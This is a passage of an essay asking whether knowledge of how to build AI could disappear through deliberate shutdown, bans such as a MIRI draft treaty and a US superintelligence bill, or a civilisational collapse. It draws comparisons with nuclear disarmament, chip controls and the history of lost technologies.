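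Suppose that all AI systems are shut down and all training stops. A pool of 167 people would fall to 50 in nine years, compared with 23 years for a pool of 1,000. Even nine years may be optimistic, because many of the 167 would never have trained a large model without AI doing most of the work.

However, switching the systems off would not destroy them. Many people have copies of the open weights, and anyone with a copy and a dozen or so working chips could start a system again. Human skill would matter most if nobody could restart one, or if everyone obeyed an order not to. Such an order would threaten the know-how much more in 2047 than in 2027, when most of the people who built these systems by hand are still working.

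## What could make AI know-how disappear, by choice or by catastrophe?

Switching off every AI system would not make people forget how to build one, just as dismantling every warhead would not make them forget how to build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought nuclear disarmament would last only if governments controlled uranium and plutonium, the states that want nuclear weapons stopped wanting them, and the skill of making them faded. They complained that governments had worked almost entirely on controlling the materials, perhaps because inspectors can count them.

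They said least about changing what states want. They agreed with the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky that countries have to feel safer without nuclear weapons, but doubted that argument alone could bring this about. They admitted that they had not begun to work out how to make disarmament permanent.

### Taking a weapons programme apart

In Ritchie's account, a nuclear weapons programme consists of materials, skills, institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons, such as national prestige. In weak decline, these parts are separated but intact, so people can put them back together. In strong decline, the parts themselves have decayed, because the experts have gone or somebody has destroyed the equipment. Weak decline roughly corresponds to abandonment, and strong decline to uninvention. Ritchie does not think anyone can guarantee that disarmament will last. A state that wanted the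 bomb back regardless of time and cost would probably get it, so the aim is to make that as hard as possible.

Ritchie's main example is the United States in the 1990s, where the government had no intention of disarming. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and ambitious officers had less reason to specialise in them. The Oak Ridge plant that made uranium parts shut in 1994 after safety violations and did not restart until late in the decade. Some critics called this "erosion by design". The government eventually spent heavily to reverse the decline, which Ritchie takes as a sign that a weapons complex decays unless somebody keeps repairing it.

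Even a funded effort to stay ready can fail. Staff at the Nevada test site held exercises for a possible return to nuclear testing and kept a list of experienced retirees to call on. But a 2021 Johns Hopkins University study, cited by Ritchie, concluded that the United States would struggle to test within the official timeline of two to three years. The study quoted John Hopkins, a former associate director of Los Alamos, who thought testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". The Department of Energy had said in 2017 that a simple test would take only six to ten months if the government waived some rules. These views may conflict less than they seem to, since a simple test needs few of the instruments that make a test useful to designers.

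*Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) asks whether disarmed states could deter one another by staying ready to rearm. The obstacles it lists include relearning, keeping skilled staff and resisting gradual decay. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes Christopher Ford as reporting that, according to some experts, rebuilding existing American warheads years later with entirely new staff "might scarcely be possible at all". Those experts were discussing how to reproduce sophisticated designs quickly and reliably, so their view is not evidence that a crude bomb would be out of reach.

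Ford also saw a danger in staying ready to rebuild, because in a crisis each country would have a reason to start first, for fear of losing the race. In *Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability* (Ford, 2011), he adds that countries might compete in peacetime over who could rebuild fastest, which he calls a "racing race".

### South Africa gives up the bomb

NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* describes South Africa as the only state to have built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily dismantled them. It made six simple gun-type weapons in the 1980s and had started a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction on 26 February 1990, and international inspectors confirmed in 1993 that the programme was gone, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*.

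South Africa went further than most disarmament plans by also destroying records of its nuclear weapons programme. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, reports that staff destroyed the tooling and the design and production documents. They had shredded most of the classified papers by the time de Klerk told parliament about the programme in March 1993.

But the material and the experts remained. South Africa still has highly enriched uranium under international inspection, and NTI warns that the capabilities it kept made it a possible exporter of nuclear technology and expertise. The warning was reasonable, since in 2004 South African police found parts of a uranium enrichment plant meant for Libya at an engineering firm south of Johannesburg.

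South Africa has therefore stayed disarmed for more than thirty years without forgetting very much about how to build the bomb. It developed the weapons in response to a perceived Soviet threat, which disappeared, and no later government seems to have wanted them back. In MacKenzie and Spinardi's terms, changed interests and inspections of nuclear materials were enough to keep the country disarmed. The case is much weaker evidence about what shredding documents achieves, because nobody has tried to rebuild the bomb without them.

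### Chips in the place of uranium

Chips are the nearest thing AI has to uranium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty to control them. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the treaty, governments would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that finding groups of under 100 might be quite difficult.

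Chips suit this kind of control in some ways, because very few companies can make them and they wear out. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, whereas several percent of working AI chips probably fail every year. If factories stopped making them, a hidden stockpile would lose its value within decades.

The comparison fails over how much of the material somebody needs. Physics sets a minimum for a bomb, and no amount of cleverness removes it. But AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year, so that after *t* years

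*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / 3ᵗ

where *C*₀ is the number needed at the start. After a little over four years, a developer would need only a hundredth as many. The treaty's limits are also a factor of a hundred apart:

| Calculations in a training run | Rule under the draft treaty | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
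| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than two years |

If progress continued at that rate, a task that would take 16 unregistered chips two years today would take them a week four years from now. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were inspecting home computers. Control of chips will not last unless AI research slows down too, whereas a government can control uranium without stopping anyone from doing physics.

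It would probably slow down, though, even without a ban on research. The threefold rate comes from years when thousands of researchers had plenty of chips for experiments. Under the formula Cotra used for Anthropic, where the pace of discovery depends equally on labour and compute, cutting the compute for experiments to a hundredth would cut the pace to a tenth. By this rough estimate, the hundredfold saving would then take about 42 years, but AI systems running on the permitted chips could shorten that by supplying more labour.

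Changing people's interests looks harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Few people would notice if a missile silo were empty, but companies earn money from AI and much of the world uses it. Scher and colleagues expect fear to outweigh these interests once political leaders understand the danger, and they think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough for that. They concede that the political will does not exist yet.

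Without practice, AI researchers would lose their skills as weapons designers do, but existing models would retain some of that know-how. Governments could also try to move the researchers into other work. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States helped fund science centres in Moscow and Kyiv that gave former weapons scientists civilian projects. A similar scheme for AI would be affordable because the field has perhaps a thousand people at its centre, but many of the obvious alternative jobs would keep their AI skills in use.

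### What the proposed bans would do to knowledge

Most proposals for stopping AI aim to prevent people from building it and do not depend on anyone forgetting how. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama called for a treaty in June 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft deals with knowledge most directly, because it would restrict research as well as chips.

Scher and colleagues call research limits "normally a bad idea" and give three reasons for making an exception. Steady progress would undermine the limits on computing, as calculated above. A sudden advance could do so with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Somebody might also find an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips. The treaty would therefore ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, while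 exempting specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and would treat any new method as evidence of banned research.

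This would stop knowledge from growing but would not remove much of it. People could keep their papers and textbooks and go on using existing models. If the authorities approved, they could also train new ones with up to 10²⁴ calculations, about three times what GPT-3 took. That is enough practice to keep much of the skill alive, since by the earlier estimate six or seven newcomers a year could sustain a group of fifty. The skills specific to the largest training runs would fade.

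Losing all AI know-how would not really suit the treaty's supporters, who want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, once researchers know how to make it safe. That may take decades, and humanity would need people who understand AI both to do the safety research and to resume development.

A long rebuild time would also help. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the chips remain, a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence before others could react. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, that might take a decade or more. Their proposal keeps the chips because they are so useful and because a harsher treaty would be harder to agree. This creates something like Ford's problem, since rival states would still have working data centres and each would fear that the other would restart first.

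The treaty's proponents say the halt must come before AI can do much of the work of AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as the training of new ones. That deadline has become harder to meet since they wrote. In November 2026, METR reported that AI was probably responsible for most of a doubling in the speed of Anthropic's progress. By the proponents' reasoning, the treaty's permission to keep using existing models may already be too generous.

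The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the American Congress, goes further. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the agency would also supervise removing dangerous abilities from AI systems and destroying any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

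The bill also covers systems with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. It would ban anyone from developing, funding, deploying or possessing a covered system. The ban on possession matters most for know-how, because a file of weights can preserve skills its owner never had. If the government applied the ban to open-weight models, Americans would have to delete their copies, but people in other countries would still have theirs. The sponsors' summary lists no restriction on publishing research, so the ideas would stay in print.

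Del Schlangen objects in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. That seems right, though some supporters may want the bill to do so. The sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen also complains that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, without defining it. Casar said in November that a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement alone would be an important priority for the next Congress.

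### Jet engines, surveillance and lost benefits

Yann LeCun, whose early neural network read cheques for banks, has compared such efforts to acting against the jet engine before anyone had built one. In 2023 he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Engineers could not have answered then, but they later made jet engines extremely reliable.

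Supporters of a halt reply that engineers learned from engines that failed, but humanity might not survive a failed superintelligence. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, so waiting until the design is clear could be too late. These arguments answer LeCun only if a single failure could be fatal, which he doubts. His point that the technology does not exist yet has also weakened since 2023.

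Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed the jet engine independently in the 1930s, so a ban in one country would not have prevented it. Similarly, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Another objection is that a government able to track chips and question researchers could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They point out that the American government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and they suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight as safeguards.

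The comparison with concentrated power is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but much less so if it is far away. The nuclear precedent also involves a far smaller and more separate group of people. Weapons designers work at guarded sites and have security clearances, whereas AI researchers are spread across universities, start-ups and ordinary companies, and can test small ideas on a laptop. It would be hard to tell forbidden research from permitted statistics without reading a lot of private work.

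A halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues admit this, and reply that current models and specialised systems would remain available. That would preserve most of what people use AI for today, but the exemption for specialised systems would not cover new general models like the ones that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. Nobody can say what such models would have discovered during a halt of several decades.

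### Could people simply lose interest?

Ward Wilson, an American writer who campaigns against nuclear weapons, thinks arguments about disinvention overlook that people usually drop technologies that are no longer useful, without having to forget them. An opinion piece in Common Dreams makes the same case with the penny-farthing bicycle and the Stanley Steamer, a steam-powered car that sold more than ten thousand units between 1897 and 1927.

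Its best example is the hand mortar, a short gun from the 1600s that fired grenades. A soldier lit the fuse, pushed the grenade down the barrel, aimed and fired. If the gun failed to go off, the grenade exploded inside it. Any army could have equipped its soldiers with hand mortars, but the weapon had little effect on warfare because it was so dangerous to use. The piece argues that nuclear weapons are also dangerous and not very useful, and could fall out of use too.

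This convincingly explains how most technologies disappear. It offers little hope to anyone who wants AI to go away, because more than a billion people find AI useful. The penny-farthing and the steam car lost their customers to better bicycles and petrol cars. Something will probably replace today's language models too, but it is likely to be a more capable kind of AI.

The hand mortar, an early grenade launcher, is a closer parallel to what might turn people against AI, since it harmed the people who used it. If AI agents often damaged the companies that ran them, those companies would stop using them, but they would presumably look for safer ones. Armies returned to grenade launchers in the twentieth century, once they had grenades that exploded on impact and didn't need a lit fuse.

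A more modest version of Wilson's argument might apply to frontier models. Most people do not need a superintelligence to write a letter or fix a program, and if customers became content with the models they had, developers might stop paying for larger training runs. So far, though, users have dropped each model as soon as a better one appeared. Governments also want AI for their armed forces, and a state will not give that up just because the public is satisfied.

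### What would survive a collapse

A catastrophe could remove AI whether or not people wanted to keep it. Most research on recovery from a collapse of civilisation is about the more basic question of whether survivors could feed themselves and rebuild an industrial society. Luisa Rodriguez argued in a 2020 essay that humanity would probably survive even if a disaster killed 99.99 percent of people, leaving about 800,000. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill was fairly confident that survivors would eventually industrialise again, though he worried that earlier generations would have burned the most accessible coal.

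Farming would survive almost anything, because so many people know how to do it and everyone needs food. Skills that serve a large organisation are more fragile. When the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost their writing system, Linear B, which clerks had used to keep the palace accounts. Without the palaces, nobody had a reason to learn it. The Greeks went on farming and making pots, but they had no writing for roughly four centuries.

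AI research is more like the clerks' work than like farming. If a disaster killed 99 percent of people at random, about ten of the thousand or so leading specialists would survive, perhaps on different continents and with no way to find one another. Of the 100,000 or more people who know enough to learn the work, at least 1,000 would survive. A nuclear war would probably leave fewer, because AI companies cluster in and around large cities such as San Francisco, London and Beijing. The survivors would also have more urgent things to do for many years.

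Some records would outlast others. Printed books can last for centuries in a dry building, and several recent textbooks explain how to build and train a transformer. But most disks that nobody copied would become unreadable within a few decades, and the weights and nearly all the code would be lost. GitHub's film in Svalbard might outlast the disks, but it contains no useful language model.

If some region kept its electricity or restored it within a few years, the order of loss could be different. Small open-weight models run on a laptop, which a single solar panel can power. A trillion-weight model needs about 13 H100s, which together draw roughly 10 kilowatts, less than a small hydroelectric plant supplies. Survivors might well use a model for medical or engineering advice while they were still repairing roads, which would give them a strong reason to keep copying the file. They could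 go on using AI for as long as the chips lasted, even after nobody alive could make new ones.

### Whether chips or ideas would hold back a return

New chips would be much harder to recover. Many of ASML's thousands of suppliers depend on suppliers of their own. A leading chip factory costs around $20 billion, which billions of customers pay for by buying phones and computers. If 80 million people survived, one factory would cost each of them $250, not counting the machines, chemicals and power stations it needs, and they would presumably spend the money on food and housing first.

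A much smaller disaster could also stop production. A war over Taiwan might destroy most of the world's capacity to make leading AI chips while leaving nearly everyone alive. But ASML and TSMC's factory in Arizona would still exist, so the loss might last years rather than generations.

After a full collapse, survivors would have to repeat much of the original development of computing. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022. Engineers used each generation of computers to design the next, and the world grew richer throughout. Survivors would know that such chips were possible and could study old ones, which would spare them many dead ends. Even so, it seems reasonable to guess that returning to frontier AI would take a century or more after a disaster that killed 99 percent of people. It could take far longer if survivors first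 had to rebuild industry without cheap coal.

The basic ideas of machine learning came before the hardware needed to make them useful. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, before anyone had made a transistor, and Linnainmaa described backpropagation in 1970, a year before Intel's first microprocessor went on sale. Researchers then waited decades for computers fast enough to make large networks useful. If people had to redevelop the technology in the same order, they would have a long time to rediscover the basic methods while their engineers learned to make chips, even if every paper on machine learning had been lost. They could probably learn the methods from a surviving textbook instead, such as Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023), which has a chapter on transformers.
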